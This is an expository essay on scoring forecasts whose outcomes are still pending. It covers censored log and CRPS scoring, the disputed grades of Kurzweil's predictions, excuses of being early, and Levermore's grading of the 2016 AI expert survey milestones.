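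Four remedies are possible when some forecasts are rewarded earlier than others. The preferred one is to hold back all rewards until a fixed date. Making later rewards larger, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, would require knowing how impatient each forecaster is, and removing the rewards would also remove a reason to be accurate. Holding back rewards works for points on a forecasting site, but nobody can delay the reputation that a public figure gains when a "by 2030" prediction comes true in 2026.

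### Scoring only the dates that have passed

Grouping by deadline avoids the selection error by ignoring pending predictions. A scoring method can use them only if it treats "not yet" as an outcome. Statisticians call an observation right-censored when they know only that the event had not happened by the time they looked. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) sets out how to score forecasts in this situation. At Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where the three work, a flood forecast may cover only the next seven days, and the river often stays below flood level throughout.

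Their approach is to cut off the forecast in the same place as the outcome. The scorer keeps the forecast curve up to the day of scoring, combines all later dates and "never" into the single possibility "not yet", and then applies a proper scoring rule. The formulas use these symbols:

- τ (tau) is the time between the forecast and the day of scoring.
- t is the time at which the event happens.
- F(s) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time s.
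- F′(s) is the slope of the forecast curve at time s, also called the density. It gives the probability per unit of time around s.

The censored log score is

−ln F′(t), if the event happened before τ

−ln(1 − F(τ)), if the event has not happened by τ

where ln is the natural logarithm and lower scores are better. If the event has happened, the forecaster does well by having put a lot of probability close to the actual date. If it hasn't, the forecaster does well by having given a high probability to a wait of at least this length. For a pending prediction, the gap between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the ratio that the previous section used to compare them.

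The second method has a long name, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or threshold-weighted CRPS. Its formula is

∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} equals 1 if the event has happened by time s and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is therefore the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by time s?", and the integral adds up these scores over every moment from the forecast to the day of scoring. Because the Brier score is proper at each moment, the total is proper too.

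A forecaster who gave zero probability to what then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, whereas the threshold-weighted CRPS can never be worse than τ. The CRPS also gives some credit for a near miss, while the log score depends only on the density on the actual date. Both methods work if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, because neither requires the cumulative probability to reach 1.

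### An experiment with five forecasters

Taggart and colleagues tested these methods on 10,000 simulated products. Each product's time to failure is the sum of three random periods, which last three months, two months and one month on average. Five imaginary forecasters give a curve for each product, and they differ in what they know and whether they use it correctly.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster knows or believes | CRPS at month 4, failed products only | Threshold-weighted CRPS at month 6, all products | Threshold-weighted CRPS at month 12, all products |
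|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Only how long products last in general | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Muli | The length of the first period | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Hannah | The lengths of the first two periods | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | As Hannah, but thinks the third period averages half a month | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | As Hannah, but thinks the third period averages three months | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

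The researchers knew part of the correct ranking before they started. Hannah has the most information and uses it correctly, so she should beat everyone. Muli should beat Lucy, because he knows everything she knows and more. A sound scoring method has to reproduce both results, given enough cases.

About 21% of the products had failed by month 4. When the researchers scored only those, Penny did better than Hannah, with 0.237 against 0.315. Penny always expects failure too soon, and an unusually large share of the products that fail in the first four months have a short third period. Similarly, an auditor who grades only the AI milestones that have already been reached will favor forecasters who expect everything too soon.

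At month 6, the researchers scored all 10,000 products with the threshold-weighted CRPS, and Hannah was ahead of Penny by 0.232 to 0.275. She also came first on the censored log score, by 0.546 to 0.711. The sizes of the scores at months 4 and 6 can't be compared, because they cover different products and periods. But the order changed because of the method, not the two extra months, since Hannah's expected score would also have been the best at month 4 under a proper method.

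A score that includes pending cases can still be unfair if its formula treats them differently from the others. Survival-CRPS scores the curve only up to τ if the event is pending, but scores the entire curve if the event has happened. Forecasters with slow curves therefore get an extra penalty whenever an event happens, which favors those who expect events too soon. At month 2, this method put Penny ahead of Hannah by 0.005 to 0.007.

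The ranking of Muli and Omar reverses between months 6 and 12 even under a correct scoring method. Omar leads at month 6, with 0.380 to Muli's 0.440, but Muli leads at month 12, with 0.920 to Omar's 0.943. Omar knows the length of the second period, which Muli doesn't, but he expects the third period to last three times its actual average. On questions about whether a product will have failed by a given date, Omar's extra knowledge makes him the better forecaster for dates up to about six and a half months. Beyond seven months, his bias about the third period outweighs that advantage.

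The ranking at month 6 correctly described how well Muli and Omar had forecast the first six months, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a ranking of their forecasts for the whole year. An AI forecaster with good knowledge of current research but a poor understanding of later obstacles could be in Omar's position.

Their reversal also depends on the choice of score. Under the censored log score, Omar is ahead at both dates, by 0.786 to 1.140 at month 6 and 1.397 to 1.827 at month 12. The best-informed honest forecast should win under any proper score, but different proper scores can rank forecasters who fall short of it differently.

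Taggart and his co-authors also used the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare two real flood-forecasting systems. On more than 81% of the 665 forecast occasions, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within seven days. The systems' scores still differed, at 3.29 hours against 3.74, and chance would rarely produce such a difference. The method can therefore work when most events have not happened, but few AI forecasters have made hundreds of comparable predictions.

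### Two curves for the same AI milestone

Suppose that at the start of 2024 two forecasters, Early and Late, both give a 70% chance that a machine will pass a two-hour Turing test by the end of 2029. Their full curves, which give the chance of a pass by each date, differ.

| Chance of a pass by the end of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 35% | 48% | 58% | 65% | 70% |
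| Late | 2% | 6% | 14% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Suppose that no machine has passed by the end of 2025. Early gave this a probability of 65%, for a log score of −ln(0.65) = 0.43. Late gave it 94%, for a score of −ln(0.94) = 0.06. With yearly forecasts, a simple version of the threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier scores at the end of each year:

Early: 0.20² + 0.35² = 0.16

Late: 0.02² + 0.06² = 0.004

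Late leads on both measures, although neither forecaster's deadline has passed. The lead is weak evidence, because the gap in log scores corresponds to a ratio of only 1.4 to 1 in Late's favor. A serious comparison would average the scores over many milestones.

The next table shows the lead under two possible outcomes. If a machine passes in 2026, the log score uses the probability each forecaster gave to that particular year, which was 13% for Early and 8% for Late.

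| What has happened | Log score, Early | Log score, Late | Yearly CRPS, Early | Yearly CRPS, Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pass by the end of 2025 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| A pass during 2026 | 2.04 | 2.53 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| No pass by the end of 2029 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.85 |

If the pass comes in 2026, Early scores better than Late on both measures. Late still forecast 2024 and 2025 more accurately, but Early's advantage in 2026 is larger than Late's combined advantage in those two years.

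If no machine passes by the end of 2029, the log scores are equal, because both forecasters gave that outcome 30%, and Late loses the earlier lead on this measure. Late still has the better CRPS, having given a lower probability of a pass by the end of each earlier year. That difference matters to someone who had to act on the forecasts in those years, but not to an auditor who wants to know only which forecaster gave the final outcome a higher probability. Since the two rules can produce different winners, the auditor should choose one before seeing the outcomes.

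### What a forecaster has to publish

If Early and Late had published only "70% by 2029", nobody could have scored them at the start of 2026. A curve that reaches 70% in 2029 could have been anywhere between 0% and 70% at the end of 2025, so the log score for two years without a pass could be anything from 0 to 1.20. An auditor could assume a constant yearly chance, but neither forecaster believed the chance was constant, so the score would depend partly on the auditor's assumption.

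A forecast that gives one probability for one deadline should be given a Brier score only after that deadline, even if the event happens sooner. Scoring such forecasts early only when they succeed would bias the results toward successes, because it leaves out forecasts of events that have not happened yet. An earlier check is possible if each forecaster gives several dates with a probability for each, as in a 2016 survey of AI experts.

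Many AI forecasters publish a median date. A median is one kind of quantile, which here means a date by which the forecaster gives the event a stated probability. Taggart and colleagues prove that quantiles can have proper scores even when some events are still pending. However, a quantile's score is not very informative before its date arrives. Scoring in 2026 treats every later date as "after 2026", so a median of 2028 and a median of 2060 get the same score.

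In the five-forecaster experiment, Lucy's and Muli's 90% dates both fell after month 6 for about 97% of the products. The scores at month 6 therefore could not reliably show that Muli was better, even with 10,000 cases. The researchers needed 500,000. Quantiles with earlier dates are more useful for an early check. For example, Early's 10% date falls in 2024 and Late's in 2026, so a scorer can tell the two forecasts apart at the end of 2025.

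An average expected date cannot have a proper score of this kind at all. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that an event happens in exactly one year. One puts the remaining 10% on year 11 and the other puts it on year 41, so their average waits are

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 years

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 years

The two curves give the same probability to every outcome that could be observed in the first ten years. A score that uses only those ten years therefore cannot reward the first forecaster for answering two years and the second for answering five, even though both averages are well within the period. Averages have a further problem for AI milestones: a forecaster who gives even a 1% chance that the milestone never comes has an infinite average wait, but can still name a median.

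### Forecasts that have run for different lengths of time

Taggart and his co-authors assume that every forecast has had the same time to come true. A list of AI predictions usually mixes old and new ones, so in 2026 a forecast from 2016 has had ten years and one from 2024 has had only two. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to waiting times that vary.

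If the scorer knows how long each forecast has run, the same formula works with a separate τ for each forecast. This covers most dated AI predictions, since the scorer usually knows when they were made. Comparisons between forecasters should still use the same set of predictions, because the CRPS adds up errors over time and errors have had longer to build up in older forecasts.

Medical studies often pose a harder problem, because if a patient falls ill during a study, nobody learns when that patient would otherwise have dropped out. The CRPS depends on that missing date, so Jonkers and colleagues average the score over the dates on which observation might have ended. They estimate the probabilities of those dates separately from the forecast. The censored log score doesn't require this averaging, because its value is the same for every possible date.

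In simulations with four patterns of dropout, all the scores that used the separate estimate ranked the true forecast first. Scores from an earlier approach, which takes its weights from the forecast being scored, sometimes ranked a false forecast first. In the pattern where the competing forecasts were designed to exploit this weakness, three of the five scores that used the earlier approach ranked the true forecast last.

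No adjustment can replace data from years that have not yet passed. Jonkers and his co-authors note that estimating five-year risk from two years of observation depends on extrapolation. Similarly, Late's good score at the end of 2025 does not directly test the jump from 30% to 70% that Late expects between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029.

Their method also assumes that, given the information available to the forecaster, when observation ends is unrelated to how close the event was. In their data on kidney injury in intensive care, observation ends when a patient is discharged or dies. Unrecorded differences in how ill patients are could affect both when observation ends and the risk of kidney injury. A scorer generally cannot tell from the data alone how large the resulting error is.

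AI records could have the same problem. The operators of a benchmark might retire it because models are about to master it, so the record loses milestones that were close. A forecasting site might abandon questions on which nothing seems to be happening, so the record loses milestones that were probably far away. Scoring every forecast on one calendar date avoids both problems, provided nobody chose the date because of a recent breakthrough.

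## After the deadline: late, wrong or never

A missed deadline shows that the predicted date was wrong, but the event may still happen. How much the miss should lower confidence that it will happen depends on what the forecaster expected if the deadline passed without it.

Suppose two forecasters both gave an event a 70% chance of happening by the deadline. Ann gave it a 20% chance of happening later and a 10% chance of never happening, while Bob put those chances at 5% and 25%. If the deadline passes without the event, each has 30 percentage points left, so Ann should now give a late arrival a probability of 20/30, or 67%, and Bob should give it 5/30, or 17%. Saying "I was only early" would therefore fit Ann's original forecast but contradict Bob's. If a forecaster published only a date, nobody can check that claim against the forecast.

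People can't agree that Ann was early until the event happens, and for some forecasters who ask for more time, it never does. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", according to the software engineer Dan Luu, who graded the records of well-known futurists in 2022. Luu also discusses Kurzweil's 2001 prediction that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 Kurzweil expected this by 2029, so the wait he predicted had grown from 10 years to 13.

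### "Off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, and he went back to many of them after their forecasts failed. He describes their defences in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, lists three from the fourth chapter: "off on timing", "close call" and "bad luck".

An expert who predicted in 1992 that Quebec would leave Canada within five years could have used three defences. Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point, so the expert could have claimed a close call or blamed bad luck for the margin of roughly 54,000 votes. The expert could also have pleaded bad timing, which is a bolder claim because it means Quebec will still leave. The referendum result is evidence for the first two defences, but only Quebec's departure could establish the third.

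Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed such defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true, particularly if they had been confident. The defences were also more popular among the experts he called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, than among foxes, who combine many smaller ones. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that foxes were more willing to change their minds after a surprise and more likely to remember their past mistakes. Foxes also forecast better, and hedgehogs still scored worse when Tetlock gave experts some credit for their explanations.

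This pattern is a good reason to distrust the defence, though it doesn't show that any particular expert was wrong to use it. If luck in timing makes some forecasts fail narrowly, it must make others succeed narrowly, yet experts who had been right seldom told Tetlock that they had almost been wrong.

Sometimes a forecast is wrong only about timing. A demographer may know from a country's birth rate that its population will begin to shrink, but not know the year. If the forecast names 2030 and the decline starts in 2033, a grader who marks the whole forecast wrong loses useful information. The demographer's excuse is easier to believe if the forecast gave a range of dates, if births had nearly fallen below deaths by 2030, or if the demographer would have allowed an opponent the same three years.

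Checking an excuse of this kind means keeping the old question open, which few people do. *Long range subjective probability* returns to questions about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons that Tetlock's experts answered in 1988 and 1997. Those questions could be fully resolved only in 2022.

### How Kurzweil's record earned both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, describes the world of 2009 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided that description into 147 predictions and graded them himself. He found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% his admirers often quote.

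When Kurzweil graded his predictions in October 2010, the 12 he called "essentially correct" had not fully come true, but he expected them to within a year or two. For example, he had predicted that by 2009 a top supercomputer would be capable of 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second. IBM was already building such a machine, Sequoia, which started in 2012 as planned, with a theoretical peak of about 20 petaflops. This prediction therefore came true three years late. Kurzweil had reason to expect that in 2010, but nobody could have known it, and he was counting new forecasts as successes for the old ones.

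He defended the 12 by pointing out that the book dates its predictions by decade, not by year. The next date in the book after 2009 is 2019, so on the loosest reading a prediction for "2009" could come true as late as 2018. That would nearly double the time allowed for a forecast made in 1999.

Kurzweil's other defence is better. In a film he was making at the time, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029, which loses him his bet with Kapor, and passes in 2033. He asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct, since he says his critics think he is off by centuries rather than four years, if it ever happens at all. If the critics did put almost no probability on the 2030s, a pass in 2033 would strongly favour his view over theirs. This is a sound argument about which forecaster was closer, but it only works if a machine does pass, and the 2029 date would still be wrong.

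Outsiders graded Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he did. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of the ratings from the nine volunteers he recruited directly, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong thought much less of Kurzweil's self-assessment than of his forecasting, which he still considered acceptable because many of the predictions were specific enough that a guess would rarely have been right.

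Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Of the ratings, 12% were "true", 12% were "weakly true" and just over half were "false".

Luu objects that the 12% is a share of votes, not of predictions, since volunteers could skip any statement they liked. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 (3%) were closest to "true". But averaging pulls disputed statements toward the middle, and by the same method only 32 (30%) were closest to "false". Anyone who quotes the 3% as Kurzweil's success rate should also give the 30% as his clear failure rate.

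Luu's own figure for Kurzweil is 7%, or 4 correct out of the 59 predictions he felt able to rate. He took them from a Wikipedia list because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited it in an article that also quoted the 86%. The list draws on several books and covers dates from 1985 to 2019, so the 7% is not based on the same 147 predictions. Luu reads each prediction strictly as written and counts near misses as wrong.

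| Grader | Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or expected to be within a year or two | 86% |
| Kurzweil, leaving out near misses | The same 147 | Entirely correct | 78% |
| Armstrong's direct volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Ratings of "true" or "weakly true" | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | The same | 30% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | The same | 24% |
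| Luu | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | True exactly as written | 7% |

Lateness explains little of the disagreement. Removing the 12 near misses lowers Kurzweil's own score only from 86% to 78%, still almost twice what Armstrong's direct volunteers gave him. Most of the remaining gap comes from how graders interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He called this essentially correct and mentioned iPods "not much larger than a credit card". Luu marked a shorter version wrong because only the book-sized computers existed and the sentence used "and", not "or". Resolution criteria written in 1999 might have settled this dispute, but a longer deadline cannot.

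### Albright's "Not Yet"

One review of old forecasts had a special grade for events that might still happen. In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list in a study published in 2002. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the scale:

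1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that has come true
2. Okay: a good prediction that has come true
3. Not Yet: it might happen but hasn't so far
4. Oops: just wrong
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight grades for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the 100 forecasts qualified.

Under this rule, "Not Yet" was a failing grade. A forecast would fail if all eight judges marked it "Not Yet", for an average of 3, just as it would if they all marked it "Oops", for an average of 4. The 45% that passed is therefore close to a strict-deadline score, and the 55% that failed includes both forecasts that might still come true and forecasts that the judges had given up on.

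Averaging also has odd effects when the judges disagree. If seven of them mark a forecast "Okay" and one marks it "Not Yet", the average is 17/8, or 2.125, and the forecast fails. If four mark it "Bingo" and four mark it "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and it passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. The scale combines how impressive a prediction was with whether it came true, so credit for boldness can offset marks from judges who think the prediction hasn't come true.

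"Not Yet" is also partly a forecast by the judges, because choosing between "Not Yet" and "Oops" in 2002 meant deciding whether something could still happen. The panel's four lowest-rated forecasts included two about human hibernation and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Hibernation may still happen. Engineers tested nuclear excavation and governments dropped it, so a judge had better evidence for rating that forecast than a passed deadline.

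Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true by 2000. He supports his reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they offered even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83%, so they should have considered every innovation on the main list likelier than that. If he is right, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident about what would happen by 2000, even if every remaining item arrives by 2050.

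### How often missed technologies arrive later

Most graders check a forecast once, around its deadline, and never go back. As a result, there are few good figures on predictions that come true late, and these depend on what the grader counts as coming true.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews several studies, including one by Fye and colleagues. They counted a forecast as successful if the technology arrived early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast had to come true between year 7 and year 13. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones 14% of the time.

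The 14% looks terrible, but the rule is hard to satisfy even for someone who knows the exact odds. If an event has a constant yearly chance and a median wait of 10 years, the probability that it arrives between years 7 and 13 is only

2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3) = 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21

Naming a different year would raise this to 22% at best. The long-range forecasters scored below 22%, but they did not do nearly as badly as a comparison with 100% suggests. The short-range forecasters scored above 22%, so they must have known more about the timing than a constant yearly chance. Neither success rate shows how many of the other forecasts came true outside the window and how many never did.

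Another project in Kott and Perconti's review, TechCast, forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. Its ten-year forecasts were off by an average of three years in one direction and one year in the other. An average like this leaves out technologies that haven't reached that level, including any that never will, because there is no arrival date from which to calculate an error.

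The psychologist Rick Parenté separates whether an event will happen from when. In a 1981 study of mental health care, forecasters predicted that 9 of 18 developments would occur and that 9 would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. That is much higher than 14%, but the two figures measure different things. The forecasters only had to answer yes or no for a 30-year period, and coin tosses would have got about half the answers right. The higher score therefore doesn't show that "if" is easier to forecast than "when".

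Kott and Perconti also graded 81 forecasts they had chosen, made between 1991 and 2000, about the military technology of 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each predicted system existed, at least as a fully tested prototype. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 66 of the 81 forecasts, or 81%, scored at least one half. When Kott and Perconti counted forecasts that had pointed to a promising direction of research, whether or not the system existed, the success rate rose to 72 of 81, or 89%.

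At least six of those 72 had scored below one half. Calling them successes treats continued research as a sign that the technology is coming, but researchers can work on something for a very long time without achieving it. The third measure might help an army decide what to fund, which is what Kott and Perconti care about, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster got a date right.

The record for AI predictions is shorter but more carefully kept. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next. By 2026 it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attributes the misses more to timing than to direction, and names two that later came true. One, from 2018, was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The other, from 2023,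 was that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model.

Two out of 23 is a minimum, since nobody has published a full recount. Adding those two would raise the share of full hits only from 48% to 51%. The report would have to list the date each miss came true to show that most of them were merely early.

### Chess in 1997 and the Turing test in 2025

In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, but it never held the title because title matches were for humans only. A grader who counts the prediction as fulfilled late treats beating the champion as close enough to being the champion. Most people would agree, but even the best-known late success in AI counts only if the grader is somewhat lenient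 about the event as well as the date.

In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 39 years later. They also predicted in the same paper that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. Nearly seventy years later, most still don't. Both predictions had failed by the end of 1968, and anyone who defended them then as merely early would have been right about chess and, so far, wrong about psychology.

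Kurzweil forecast the same chess milestone in the 1980s. He says he predicted in his book that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, but Luu gives the date in that book as 2000. Either way, his prediction came true on time. He also had nearly 30 more years of chess programs to learn from than Simon and Newell. If a grader gives all three men full marks because a computer eventually won, the grades won't show that only Kurzweil got the timing roughly right.

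Turing's forecast is harder to grade. In 1950 he expected a program to reach 30% in 50 years. GPT-4.5 scored 73% in a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, so some earlier program had probably reached 30% already. If that experiment counts, Turing was at most 25 years late.

Turing also specified that the machine would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Today's large language models need vastly more, so a strict grader could argue that a computer of the kind he described still hasn't passed. A more reasonable grader would probably accept the result and record that Turing badly underestimated the memory required, which may be part of why his predicted date was too early.

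### Grading a late arrival

The next table shows four of the late predictions discussed so far. For Turing, it uses the latest possible date.

| Prediction | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Years late | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years | 29 | 3.9 |
| Five-minute Turing test (Turing, 1950) | 50 years | 75 years | 25 | 1.5 |
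| 20-petaflop supercomputer (Kurzweil, 1999) | 10 years | 13 years | 3 | 1.3 |
| Asian chipmakers in the trade war (State of AI Report, 2018) | 1 year | About 4 years | 3 | About 4 |

Under a strict deadline, all four are misses. The State of AI Report defends this rule with the line "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." The rule is easy to apply, and forecasters gain nothing from arguing about it afterwards. But a forecaster can still do well by choosing easy events or very distant dates. The report acknowledges the first problem, noting that a prediction that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative. A strict deadline also treats a prediction that came true a month late the same as one that never came true.

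A scorer can be strict about deadlines and still be lenient about what counts as correct. The State of AI Report gives half credit for partial hits, such as a prediction that got the trend right but the company wrong, and its authors decide what qualifies. Of its ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so its score for that year is 20% without half credit and 45% with it.

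A fixed grace period of five years would make some near misses count as correct, including Kurzweil's supercomputer and the chipmaker prediction. That seems fair for Kurzweil's prediction, but much too lenient for a forecast that covered only the next twelve months. The same extension increases the chance of success far more for a short forecast than for a long one. Assuming an event has a constant chance of happening each year, two years of grace raise a forecast's chance of success from 50% to 88% if the original deadline was one year away, but only to 52% if it was 30 years away.

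Forecasters who know about the grace period can name a date two years before the one they believe in, which gets them the attention of a bold prediction without lowering their score. Announcing the extension only afterwards avoids this, but whoever grants it then knows which predictions it will help. Graders also tend to forget forecasts that put an event too late. A grace period that makes "by 2029" essentially correct when the event comes in 2031 should also make "not before 2030" essentially correct when it comes in 2028.

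Dividing the actual wait by the predicted one puts short and long forecasts on the same scale. By this measure, Turing did much better than Simon and Newell, although he was late by almost as many years. The chipmaker prediction did as badly as theirs. The ratio also has a known minimum before the event happens. By 1988, 30 years after the chess prediction, that minimum was 3.

To stop forecasters from naming very late dates, the score has to penalise ratios below 1 as well. A natural choice is the absolute value of the ratio's logarithm, which penalises an event equally for taking twice as long as predicted or half as long. If the event is sure to happen, forecasters then do best by naming their true median date. An event that may never happen has no score until it does. If the grader leaves such events out, a forecaster can predict any number of impossible things without penalty. Forecasters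 can also reset the ratio by issuing a new version of a prediction. Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy already has a ratio of at least 2.5 when measured from 2001, but the ratio is still below 1 when measured from his 2016 version.

The ratio can also show what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. Some of Kurzweil's readers think his predictions for 2009 had largely come true by 2019. If so, he might be about ten years too early on everything, or he might expect everything to take half as long as it does. For his 1999 predictions about 2009, both explanations give 2019. For those about 2019, the first gives 2029 and the second gives 2039. Regrading the 2019 predictions in 2029 would therefore do more to separate the two explanations than further argument about 2009.

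The remaining policy is to mark the event and the date separately, following Parenté's distinction between "if" and "when". It would record that Simon and Newell were right about chess and wrong about the decade. Without an end date, though, a forecaster's score for events can only rise. A forecaster could predict a long list of speculative technologies for next year, miss every date, and still get credit for each one that arrived in the following century.

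A second deadline, fixed at the start, prevents this. Say an enthusiast gives a 70% chance that a machine will pass a two-hour Turing test by the end of 2029 and a 90% chance by the end of 2039, and a sceptic gives 10% and 20%. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Outcome | Enthusiast, 2029 | Enthusiast, 2039 | Sceptic, 2029 | Sceptic, 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass in 2033 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
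| No pass by the end of 2039 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If a machine passes in 2033, as in Kurzweil's film, the sceptic scores better on the date and the enthusiast on the event. The enthusiast's total is slightly better, at 0.50 to the sceptic's 0.65, where lower is better. If no machine passes by the end of 2039, the enthusiast loses by 1.30 to 0.05. The enthusiast has therefore committed in advance to the claim "I was only early", and by 2040 it will have either helped their score or hurt it badly. Neither forecaster can improve their expected score by misstating either probability, so long as the grader waits for both deadlines.

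## What happened when AI experts' milestone forecasts were checked

In 2016, hundreds of machine-learning researchers gave several dates and probabilities for each of 32 AI milestones, so graders could start checking their forecasts within a few years. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded.

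The milestones ranged from folding laundry as well as a shop employee to writing a New York Times bestseller. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. Each researcher saw four randomly selected milestones and estimated when they would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could achieve them within a year if it chose to. A milestone could therefore be feasible before anyone had reached it.

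Some researchers named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two kinds of answer should agree, but they often didn't. For sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, the first group's median answers gave a 90% chance within 6.5 years, while the second group's gave only a 50% chance within ten.

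Grace and her co-authors turned each person's three answers into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard model for waiting times. They then averaged the curves across people and across both kinds of question. On the averaged curves, 20 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so this method cannot represent the view that a milestone may never come. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

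### How Levermore scored the forecasts

Levermore (2023) did the first detailed grading in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He checked the milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a milestone counted as "feasible" if a lab could achieve it within a year, he subtracted a year and used the probability the experts had given for each milestone being feasible within 5.5 years.

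For each milestone, he took the median years for 10%, 50% and 90% instead of using the fitted curves, and scored the experts on the highest probability whose year had passed. For writing simple Python code, the medians were 3, 10 and 20 years. Only the first had passed, so he scored the experts as having said 10%, although a straight line between the first two points gives 24%. For four milestones, even the 10% year had not yet arrived, and he rounded up to 10%.

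Levermore then used public evidence to judge whether each milestone had been reached. An unreached milestone counted as 0, but only on the question of whether it would be feasible within 5.5 years. An expert who expected it in year ten was therefore penalized very little. This is a simple version of scoring only the dates that have passed.

His published medians and judgements give these results:

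| Probability scored | Milestones | Judged met | Brier score for each one met | Brier score for each one not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The squared errors total 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about 9 milestones to be feasible by then, and he judged that 10 were. He concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

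Levermore also tested whether the experts would have done better with different dates. He reports a score of 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. Applying his stated rounding rule to the published medians gives smaller gaps, with scores of about 0.24 and 0.25. The original dates still score best, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

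It is less clear whether the experts knew which milestones would come first. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 to happen, but didn't know which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.216. The experts' unrounded score is barely better, at 0.2125. Levermore worried that his rounding had been unfair to them, but estimating the probabilities with straight lines between the stated points also gives 0.216. This raises the probabilities, which helps on some milestones and hurts on others, particularly beating the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds, which had not happened but whose probability rises to 80%.

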